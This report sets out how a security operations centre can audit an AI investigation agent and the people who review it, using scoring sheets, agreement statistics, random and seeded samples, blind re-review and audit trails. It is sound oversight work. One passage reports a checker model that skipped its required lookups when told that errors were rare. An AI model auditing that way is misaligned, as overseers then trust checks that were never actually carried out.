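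The likelihood scale is too coarse to decide whether to close a case. "Almost certain" allows an error rate of up to 5%, but reviewing closures can be worthwhile even when far fewer than 5% of them are wrong. The terms help a reader understand a report, but the decision to close should depend on the evidence rules.

According to National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics of ICD 203 agree that it raises the minimum quality of analysis, if not the maximum, although some critics see it as a way to measure the output of an outdated production line. A SOC standard should probably also aim to raise the minimum. It can stop a reviewer from passing a report with no evidence behind it, but it can't make the reviewer think of the right rival explanation.

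### Records, scope and authority

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3) in 2025. It recommends that organisations write down who does what in incident response and give those people the authority to do it. It also recommends that they use context such as asset inventories when analysing suspicious events, and compare what they find with defined criteria for an incident, taking known false positives into account.

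Any scoring sheet should cover whether investigators recorded their actions and preserved the integrity and origin of those records. It should also cover whether they looked for signs of the attack on other potential targets as well as the machines they already knew about, because a superficial search can let the attack continue elsewhere unnoticed.

Much of this guidance applies only after an organisation has declared an incident. A wrongly closed alert never leads to a declared incident, so a SOC has to extend the rules about records and scope to the cases it closes as harmless.

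### A scoring sheet with eight items

Okada and colleagues provide the detail that general standards lack. They derived 11 criteria from 13 public guidelines and their 15 interviews covering eight organisations. The criteria fall into three groups, which cover whether the report helps somebody decide what to do, whether it explains the event technically, and whether a third party could check the reasoning. Their checklist turns these criteria into dozens of questions, such as whether the behaviour matches the attack that the alert was designed to detect, and whether the recipient could realistically carry out the checks requested in the report.

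Nobody could answer dozens of questions for every alert. The researchers used only 10 to 15 per report in their own experiment, because more would have tired the raters and made them less accurate. The proposed sheet below reduces the three sources to eight items.

| Item | Pass | Fail | Does one failure sink the investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence traceable | Each decisive fact leads to a query and a record about the right machine, account and time | A decisive fact has no record, or the record concerns something else | Yes |
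| 2. Log coverage stated | For each "nothing found", the report names the log and shows that it was receiving records then | "No evidence of…" with no proof that the log was working | Yes, if the verdict relies on finding nothing |
| 3. Context checked or marked missing | Each required fact has a source valid at the time, or the mark "not found" or "not checked" | A required fact is absent without a mark, or its source is out of date | Yes |
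| 4. Rival explanation tested | The report names the strongest rival and a finding that counts against it, or says that none was available and gives no firm verdict | No rival, or only evidence that fits both explanations | Yes |
| 5. Scope complete | The agent searched for the same signs on other machines and accounts, or the report names who will | The search stopped at the machine in the alert | Yes, if the verdict is malicious |
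| 6. Confidence justified | The wording follows the agreed scale, with a reason and a fact that would change it | A bare number, or wording stronger than the evidence | No: correct the wording |
| 7. Action proportionate | The response suits the verdict and the machine's role, and somebody with authority approves it | The response could do more harm than the threat, or nobody with authority has approved it | It blocks the action but not the verdict |
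| 8. Reason recorded | The reviewer notes what decided the case, including anything learned outside the logs | Blank, or "agree with AI" | No, but the case stays open until the reviewer adds it |

The agent's report on the invented backup case fails items 2, 3 and 4, and failing any one of them is enough to reject it. Its network log had stopped, its change ticket had expired, and it gave no alternative explanation to the backup. The corrected report passes all eight items even though its verdict is "undetermined". The sheet measures how well a report supports its verdict, so a well-supported "undetermined" can score higher than a correct verdict reached by guessing.

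Reviewers may argue over how to mark an expired ticket, since it could count against both item 1 and item 3. To prevent this, the standard should say that organisational records belong only under item 3 and that a reviewer marks each fault once.

### Why the items are pass or fail

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people apply ICD 203 alike. Fifteen raters, all with postgraduate training in the humanities, scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used a version of the official rubric, which grades most items as poor, fair, good or excellent. They first had two hours of training, in which they scored sample reports alone, agreed a score in groups of three and then argued out the differences between groups.

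The training did not make single raters reliable. Their total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging six raised it to 0.77. Dropping one item, on the use of visual information, raised the correlation for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters did.

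The raters' complaints explain some of the disagreement. They struggled to separate "fair" from "good", some items measured several things at once, and a report could earn marks just for having the right headings. The rubric also didn't say how to combine the items, so each rater may have weighted them differently. Pass-or-fail items remove the need to choose between grades. Reviewers also don't have to weigh a critical failure against other items, because it fails the report by itself. If a SOC added up points instead, a report built around an invented web address could still score seven out of eight.

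These raters had never used the rubric before, and they had all the information for each problem. Experienced analysts might agree more often, but Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder to assess. Most SOCs cannot assign three reviewers to every alert, but they could still use three for a monthly test of the standard and for closures where a mistake would be very damaging.

### Letting a model fill in the sheet

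A language model can do part of the scoring. Okada and colleagues built MESSALA, a tool that scores a report twice and combines the results. It scores once from the checklist alone and once after breaking each question into specific points to look for. They compared its scores with practitioners' average scores on 755 checklist answers from 50 reports, 40 of them real.

MESSALA's best correlation was 0.66, with GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers cite earlier work that treats about 0.6 as acceptable. A simple prompt with the same model and checklist reached 0.65, so MESSALA hardly improved the ranking. But its scores were closer to the practitioners', with a typical error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale instead of 1.24, because the simple prompt produced scores that were too high. With the small model Gemma 3 12B, MESSALA's correlation was only 0.38.

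The researchers then planted faults in 44 good reports, for instance by keeping the conclusion and deleting the reasons for it. MESSALA identified 29 of the faults clearly and nine partly, while the simple prompt identified 16 clearly and 15 partly. One report called an alert a false positive because the traffic was "used for business purposes". MESSALA flagged the lack of evidence for this, but the simple prompt let it pass. The test contained no sound reports, so it didn't measure how often MESSALA would find fault with good work. Three practitioners who compared the comments on other reports found MESSALA's more useful but slightly less accurate, and one said that MESSALA dwelt on minor issues.

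All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was benign, so the study provides little evidence of how well a model would judge a report of an attack. The models are also old, and newer ones may well score better. But even a stronger model that read only the report could not tell that the dates on a change ticket are wrong, though it could notice that they are missing. A model costs about four cents and takes about three minutes per report, so it could reasonably check for missing statements before a person checks whether the statements are true.

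### Testing agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out whether the standard works, a SOC can have two reviewers score the same 100 investigations without seeing each other's answers. Here is one possible result:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 86 of the 100, which sounds good. But both pass most reports, so they would often agree by luck. If each handed out 87 passes and 13 fails at random, they would both pass 75.7% of the reports (0.87 × 0.87) and both fail 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), which makes 77.4% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

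kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* gives two common scales for values in between. On one, 0.38 is "fair", and on the stricter one it is "minimal". With only 100 investigations, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.6.

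Kappa is low here partly because failures are rare. If the reviewers had both passed 43 and both failed 43, and still split on 14, agreement would still be 86% but kappa would be 0.72. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) calls this the kappa paradox and describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how rare a category is. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.82.

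The same thing happens in real audits. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), two raters each agreed with a senior colleague on more than 90% of 1,170 decisions. Their kappas were 0.63 and 0.71, and their AC1 values were 0.89 and 0.93.

Geijer and colleagues advise reporting at least two measures, which should support the same conclusion. When they don't, a SOC should look at the failures, since the review exists to find them. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) recommends measuring agreement on the rare category separately. In the table above, the reviewers issued 26 fails between them, including 12 on the six reports that both failed, so agreement on fails is 12/26, or 46%. Agreement on passes is 92%. When one reviewer failed an investigation, the other passed it slightly more often than not, which the 86% overall agreement rate and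 the AC1 of 0.82 don't show.

A SOC should therefore report all three figures, and compare its kappa only with earlier tests that had a similar share of failures.

### Revising the items that split reviewers

The overall figure can't show which item caused the disagreement, so the SOC has to repeat the calculation for each item. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 sets of records. Agreement was at least 90% on every item, but one item with 97% agreement had a kappa of only 0.03 because nearly all the answers were the same. On the few items with lower agreement, a single rater accounted for most of the disagreement. In a case like that, rewording the item would be a mistake, and talking to the rater would help more.

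For each split, the two reviewers should point to the words in the sheet and the record that decided their answer. Suppose nine of the 14 splits came from item 3, because an early draft said only "context checked". One reviewer passed any report that cited a change ticket, while the other opened the tickets and failed reports whose tickets had expired. Both followed the draft. Changing the wording to "a source valid at the time" resolves the disagreement.

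If the new wording turned seven of those nine splits into shared fails and two into shared passes, agreement would rise to 95% and kappa to about 0.81. The SOC would have to confirm this on fresh investigations, because the reviewers will remember the ones they argued about. If reviewers still disagree on an item after two or three revisions, the SOC can divide it into two questions or drop it.

Okada and colleagues revised their checklist in much the same way. A practitioner and one of the researchers scored ten real reports separately, then reworded the items on which they differed most. They accepted the checklist once their judgements of whether an item was satisfied matched for more than 60% of the items. That is a low bar, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half.

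As with Elastic's 92%, high agreement does not prove that the judgements are correct. If both reviewers had accepted expired tickets, their kappa would still have been high.

### Learning to judge work that nobody does by hand

Reviewers applying a standard still need to be able to recognise a weak rival explanation or a suspicious gap in a log. Agents are taking over the casework from which people used to learn this. Munshaw reports in *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* that Kyle Falkenhagen of the security company Sophos expects a generation of staff "who can supervise AI but can't function without it". Gartner forecasts that up to 75% of SOC teams may face this loss of skill by 2030. Sophos sells security services, but the concern is reasonable.

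ODNI requires intelligence analysts to train on its standards every year and uses the results of product reviews to improve that training. NIST recommends training people for their specific role in an incident and suggests exercising procedures periodically. Neither document shows how much this improves judgement, and experiments have had mixed results. A structured process made the junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study more accurate. However, a 20-hour AI course did not stop physicians from following wrong advice, and Marcoci and colleagues' raters were still unreliable after two hours of practice, so a single course is unlikely to be enough.

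Regularly investigating alerts by hand is the most direct way to keep the skill. A reviewer could investigate two alerts a week without the agent, and only then compare the result with the agent's report. If 1% of alerts are attacks, those roughly 100 investigations a year would include about one attack, and the reviewer would mostly practise closing harmless cases. The SOC should therefore add recordings of past attacks, including some that the agent or a colleague missed.

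New reviewers need more practice with the standard than experienced ones. They could start by investigating alone, then score finished reports alongside an experienced reviewer. They would sign off closures by themselves only once the two regularly fail the same reports. Agreement on passes would be a poor test, because a trainee who passed every report would match every pass the experienced reviewer gave.

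Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right, because one who wrongly accepts a benign verdict usually hears nothing more about it and may take the silence as a sign of good judgement. After each practice exercise, the SOC should show reviewers what happened and which item on the sheet would have exposed the error. For live cases, it should tell them when a backup owner replies or somebody reopens a case they closed.

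## Auditing the agent and its reviewers

Wrongly closed cases rarely reopen by themselves, so a SOC has to look for them. It usually knows its overturn rate, the share of reviewed verdicts that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the agent is good, or that reviewers accept whatever it gives them. Elastic's 92% agreement, or 8% overturn rate, is ambiguous in the same way.

### Two SOCs with the same overturn rate

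Suppose two SOCs each have people review 10,000 benign closures in a month.

| | SOC A | SOC B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the agent closed as benign | 10 | 100 |
| Attacks the reviewers caught | 8 | 15 |
| Harmless cases the reviewers reopened | 12 | 5 |
| Verdicts overturned | 20 (0.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Attacks still closed as benign | 2 | 85 |

The overturn rate mixes three quantities. If *e* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that they wrongly change, then

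overturn rate = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The SOC has to measure *e*, *r* and *f* separately, because one number can't determine all three. It can estimate *e* by having somebody reinvestigate a random sample, *r* by planting errors, and *f* by following each overturned case until its cause is known.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats the overturn rate as a starting point for further investigation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a test under which an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate does not guarantee meaningful review either, because a reviewer can produce one by escalating everything.

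Some cheaper signs help to tell a good agent from an inattentive reviewer:

| Measurement | Good agent, careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Long enough to open the decisive records | A few seconds, whatever the case |
| Reasons for accepting | Name a record or a person | "Agree with AI" |
| Verdicts noted before seeing the agent's | Seldom differ from the agent's | Missing, or dropped as soon as the agent disagrees |

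Reviewers may also be afraid to disagree. The Dutch regulator cites a study of Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles and staff could correct the result. They rarely did, partly because a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check any correction and they would have to explain it. A SOC that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overturns a verdict creates the same pressure, so it should also ask for one when the reviewer agrees.

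### What 300 clean cases prove

A SOC can estimate how many attacks the agent has closed as benign by reinvestigating a random sample of closures. Suppose it samples 300 and finds no missed attack. If a share *p* of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. So at 95% confidence, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 100 attacks in 10,000 closures.

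A handy approximation is to divide three by the sample size:

| Closures sampled, none wrong | Miss rate could still be | Attacks in 10,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 4,300 | 0.07% | 7 |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, so the last row is somewhat pessimistic. The 0.07% in that row is the break-even point for reviews when a missed attack costs $50,000. No SOC will reinvestigate 4,300 closures a month to check whether it is below 0.07%. A SOC can reach a similar number of closures by combining a year of monthly samples, but only if the agent and the organisation have stayed much the same.

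A sample will probably contain no missed attacks even when there are a few among the closures. If 10 of 10,000 closures are missed attacks, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 74% of the time. If the sample does contain one, the best estimate of their share of closures is 0.33%, and the true share could be as high as 1.6%.

The precision of a sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, but security companies tend to describe their samples as percentages. PwC, which sells a tool for checking every ticket, says that SOCs usually sample about 10% of tickets. Analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI SOC, evaluate a random 5% of alerts, according to *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025). If reviewers find no misses in a 5% sample of 10,000 closures, which is 500 cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%. It could be as high as 14% if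 they find none in a 10% sample of 200 closures, because that sample has only 20 cases.

Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* and InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* both borrow from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured goods that sets how many items to inspect in a batch of a given size and how many defects fail the batch. Missed attacks are less tolerable than manufacturing defects, so the security company Wirespeed fails the whole batch over a single missed attack and then reviews every detection by hand. Even under this rule, if 10,000 closures included 10 missed attacks, a sample of 500 would contain none of them, and so pass the batch, 60% of the time.

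### Sampling risky closures more heavily

A SOC can find more errors with the same effort by sampling more heavily where it expects them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closures involve administrator accounts, sensitive systems or missing context, and that 20 of these are wrong, along with five of the other 9,000. On average, a simple random sample of 300 would include fewer than one of the 25 missed attacks, while a sample of 200 from the risky group and 100 from the rest would include about four.

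It then has to weight the results because it over-sampled the risky group. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI, gives each sampled event a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number sampled from it. Here each risky closure in the sample represents five (1,000/200) and each ordinary one represents 90 (9,000/100). If the reviewers find four missed attacks in the risky sample and none in the ordinary one, the estimate is 4 × 5 + 0 × 90 = 20 missed attacks among all 10,000 closures, or 0.2%. Without weights, four missed attacks in 300 sampled closures would give an estimate of 133.

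The medical audit also sorts the events in each group by case and draws them at regular intervals from a random starting point, so that the sample rarely includes two events from the same patient. A SOC could sort closures by detection rule and sample them in the same way, so that one noisy rule doesn't fill the sample.

A SOC that concentrates its review on risky closures learns less about the others. Finding no missed attacks in a sample of 100 ordinary closures is still consistent with up to about 265 among all 9,000, and a single one in the sample would add 90 to the estimate. A SOC that wants a useful upper limit on the total number of missed attacks has to keep the ordinary sample fairly large.

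### Blind re-review

All these calculations assume that the person who reinvestigates a closure always recognises a missed attack. If they caught only 83%, like the analysts in Bono's trial who worked without the agent's verdict, the 99 attacks that a clean sample of 300 allows would become about 120. If they caught 54%, like the analysts who saw the verdict, the figure would be about 185.

That is a good reason for blind re-review, in which a second analyst sees the evidence but not the verdict. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this with some of its firearms cases. Managers hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which the second examiner can read in an ordinary check. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind checks. They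 settled all eight by discussion, without needing a third examiner. That is a lot of disagreement between trained people looking at the same bullets, but there is no matching figure for ordinary checks, so the effect of hiding the notes is unknown.

When a second analyst in a SOC reviews a case without seeing the agent's verdict, they should start from the alert and have access to the logs, because an analyst who sees only the rows the agent retrieved can't find evidence its search missed. The sample should also include some cases that the agent called malicious, because if every case is a benign closure, the analyst will know the verdict without seeing it.

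The second analyst will raise false alarms too. In Bono's trial, the group without verdicts called 35% of harmless emails malicious. At that rate, an analyst reviewing 300 correct closures would wrongly report 105 missed attacks. A SOC should therefore count a missed attack only after a third person has confirmed it, if necessary with the system's owner.

Some cases will stay undetermined because the second analyst has no more context than the agent had, for example when a network log stopped recording. The SOC should report these cases separately. If a sample of 300 cases has no confirmed attacks and 12 undetermined cases, between 0% and 4% of the sample were attacks.

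PwC's tool gives the whole job to another model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a checker of financial drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up the original figures, but when its instructions gave the true error rate as 2%, it looked up nothing in three cases out of four. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. A SOC that uses a model as an auditor should make the lookups compulsory, because the errors the model is looking for are much rarer than 2%.

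### Planting cases with known answers

Random samples measure the verdicts, but a SOC needs seeded cases to measure the reviewers. These are test cases with known answers that the SOC mixes in with real ones. The Dutch regulator recommends a similar practice called mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether staff object.

Where the seed enters determines what it tests. If a red team imitates an attack on a live system, the seed arrives as an ordinary alert and tests the agent first. The reviewer sees a wrong verdict only if the agent makes a mistake. To test the reviewer directly, the SOC has to give them a wrong report, as Bono did. It should also plant some sound reports, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

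Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewers could be missing anything from one error in eight to more than half. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%.

Airports have far more experience of this. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether the threat was a projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport, where the system altered the images of 2.9% of bags.

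The study examined how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones. Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the study recommends at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. A SOC reviewer who handles 30 cases a day, 3% of them seeded, would need over five months to reach 100 tests. Results from twenty seeded cases can therefore provide some information about a team, but they don't justify disciplining anyone.

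Scores on projected threats also predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing. But officers found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than they achieved on projected threats. A SOC should likewise expect its catch rate on seeded cases to overstate its catch rate on real ones.

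The projections became less informative over time. As average scores passed 90%, officers' scores bunched near the top, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The officers may have improved or come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest pictures when the average approaches 90%.

Planting errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the screens contained one. Adding 50 test screens that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real ones with hardly any extra false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the students improved mostly at finding the kind that appeared often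 in the tests. Searching for letters is very different from reading logs, but a SOC that plants only phishing emails shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at spotting stolen passwords.

### Realism, disclosure and safe handling

Staff quickly learn to recognise bad fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images and found a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. People may then search for the flaws instead of the weapons.

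The Houston laboratory slips invented cases into its normal work, with a target of 5% of the caseload. Analysts completed 901 by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting on the form was too neat to be a police officer's, and others because several kits had consecutive case numbers. One examiner recognised the gun from the laboratory's own collection. Staff earned a gift card for spotting a test and lost a dollar for a wrong guess, and the laboratory used their reasons for suspecting a case to improve the next batch.

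The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which may reflect good work, easy cases or both. The tests still exposed faults in procedure. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, and the laboratory added another check.

Realistic tests are harder to create in a SOC because careful reviewers look outside the report. If an invented employee has no entry in the staff directory, only reviewers who don't check the directory will treat the case as real. It is safer to build a seed from a confirmed past attack, change the names and dates consistently, and add matching records to every source a reviewer might open. The coordinator should log recognised tests separately, because counting them as catches would inflate the score.

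Staff should know that seeding happens, but not when or where. Keeping the whole programme secret would damage trust once staff found out. Announcing each test would distort the result, because people may behave differently when they know a case is a test, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and says that how an organisation explains the monitoring can help prevent this. In *Covert Testing*, the US airport security agency says its tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, not to catch out individual officers.

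A planted attack must not set off a real response. Houston kept the DNA profiles from its test cases out of the national database, and told police officers when a test carried their names so that they would not give it away if an analyst rang. A SOC needs similar precautions:

- One coordinator outside the review team holds the list of seeds and is reachable on every shift.
- Software holds back any response to a seed, such as disabling an account or notifying a customer, before it takes effect.
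- Seeds never enter the case history that the agent reads, where they would become false precedents.
- Reviewers treat every case as real until the coordinator says otherwise.

The last rule matters because an attacker could benefit if a reviewer assumes that an odd case is a test. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers had to inspect the bag again after the projected weapon disappeared, in case the bag also held a real weapon.

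### What the record must hold

When an audit finds a missed attack, somebody has to work out why neither the agent nor the reviewer caught it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "observability debt" for an error that nobody can diagnose because the records don't show which steps depended on which. The audit trail, the stored record of what the agent and the reviewer did, should include at least the following.

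| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Nobody knows which configuration made the error or whether it is still running |
| Tickets, staff records and asset entries as they stood | An engineer extends the expired backup ticket the next day, and a link to it then shows a valid approval |
| Every query in full, with its time range and results | Nobody can see that the search left out the computer's name |
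| Failed lookups, including timeouts and refused permissions | "Not checked" turns into "not found" |
| The agent's original report and confidence score | The corrected version hides the mistake |
| When the reviewer opened and decided the case, and which records they opened | A ten-second approval looks like a ten-minute one |
| What the reviewer changed and why | Knowledge from outside the logs looks like a guess |
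| Actions taken and who approved them | The SOC can't tell who authorised a harmful response |

The SOC should save the log rows that decided the finding in a store that neither the agent nor the reviewer can edit. Running the agent again can't replace this record, because the agent may choose different queries, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, or the SIEM may have deleted the logs.

Such a store collects a lot of sensitive material. When a lookup gave the agent only an answer instead of a full staff record, the SOC only needs to keep that answer, with its source and time.

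### When to test again

Audit results describe one agent in one organisation. The verdicts can change after a new model, a reworded prompt or an added data source, or after a merger, a new backup system or a move to remote work. After any of these changes, the SOC should not combine new audit samples with earlier ones. If it changes what reviewers see, for instance by adding a one-click approval button, it should also test the reviewers again.

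Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

The quickest re-test uses a fixed set of old cases with known answers and the context saved from the time. Because language models don't always give the same answer twice, the SOC also needs to know how much the old configuration's verdicts vary between identical runs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, recommends comparing configurations alongside unchanged repeats, in the same period and on fixed model versions. Suppose the old agent changes 6 of 200 verdicts between two identical runs. If the new agent differs from it on 8, that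 could easily be ordinary variation. If it differs on 30, somebody should read all 30 before the new version closes any cases, starting with the attacks it now labels benign.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's best-known rule on human oversight, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary investigation agent probably isn't one. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. However, Recital 55 clearly says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but they guide how the Act is interpreted.

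Annex III also lists systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An agent that gives employees a risk score, or whose findings are used in disciplinary decisions, could fall under that entry, so its owner should take legal advice.

Even for systems that qualify, the duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the regulation postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Once these requirements apply, Article 14 will require, among other things, that the people overseeing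 a high-risk system can override it and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Isolating a laptop for an hour is unlikely to have such an effect, but suspending an employee because an agent classified their downloads as theft might. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announces the Dutch regulator's final guidelines. The regulator quotes European guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". An organisation would find it hard to argue that a reviewer who approves every verdict in seconds meets that standard.

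In its checklist for overseeing automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), asks for controls in proportion to the risk. The items that the law firm DLA Piper highlights include logs, performance indicators, an analysis of causes after failures, and authority for staff to override the system. A SOC outside the scope of these rules could still use the checklist to test its own arrangements.

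For most SOCs, the rules on reporting incidents matter more. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Article 23 requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours that includes a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact. They must send a final report within a month of that notification, describing the incident and its likely root cause. The GDPR also gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data.

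An organisation needs a good record of the agent's work to meet NIS2's deadlines, although the directive does not prescribe how to log it. Suppose the agent closes an alert on Monday, and an analyst reopens it on Thursday and finds an intruder. The regulator may ask when the organisation became aware. The audit trail should show what the agent had retrieved on Monday, whether a person saw it, and when somebody first had good reason to believe there was an incident.

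### A one-month audit of 10,000 benign closures

Suppose a SOC closes 10,000 alerts as benign each month. The agent closes 9,000 ordinary ones alone, and people review the other 1,000, which involve sensitive systems, administrator accounts or missing context. Before the month begins, the SOC records the agent's configuration, and a coordinator prepares the seeds.

Each week, the coordinator draws 75 ordinary and 25 reviewed closures at random, adds 10 cases that the agent called malicious, and gives all 110 to analysts who haven't seen them. The analysts record a verdict before they see the agent's. The draw is weekly so that they find missed attacks while the logs still exist and they may still be able to stop the intruder. Over the same month, the coordinator plants 20 wrong benign verdicts and 10 correct ones among the 1,000 closures that people review.

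| Check | Result | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of the 9,000 ordinary closures, blind | No missed attack | Carry on, and add the sample to next month's if nothing has changed |
| | One | Respond to the attack, then recheck the month's other closures under the same rule |
| | Two or more | People review every closure of the affected alert types until the SOC has fixed the cause |
| 100 of the 1,000 reviewed closures, blind | One missed attack | Find out why both the agent and the reviewer passed it |
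| | Two or more | Recheck the other 900 |
| 20 planted errors | 18 or more caught | Make the next ones harder |
| | 12 to 17 caught | Look for a pattern in the misses, change the display or the training, and repeat |
| | 11 or fewer caught | Hide the agent's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own, and retest |
| 10 planted sound reports | Three or more rejected | Check whether the standard or fear of blame is driving needless escalations |
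| Undetermined cases in the 400 closures | More than 20 | Repair the missing logs or context sources before drawing conclusions about the agent |
| 20 audit trails, read by somebody new to the case | Any that don't explain the decision | Fix the logging before the next audit |

If neither blind sample contains a missed attack, up to about 90 missed attacks could still remain among the 10,000. Each missed attack found in the ordinary sample represents an estimated 30, and each one found in the reviewed sample represents an estimated 10.

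The cut-offs for planted errors assume a target catch rate of 80%. If reviewers catch 11 of 20, the top of the 95% interval is only 77%, so they are almost certainly below the target. Catching 18 is encouraging, but the interval still extends down to 68%, which is below the target.

At 20 minutes a case, the 440 blind reviews take about 147 hours, close to a month's full-time work for one analyst. A SOC that can't spare that much time at once could spread the same samples over a quarter, drawing about 25 ordinary and 8 reviewed closures a week. It would then wait three months for the same precision, and would have to start again if the model changed during that time.
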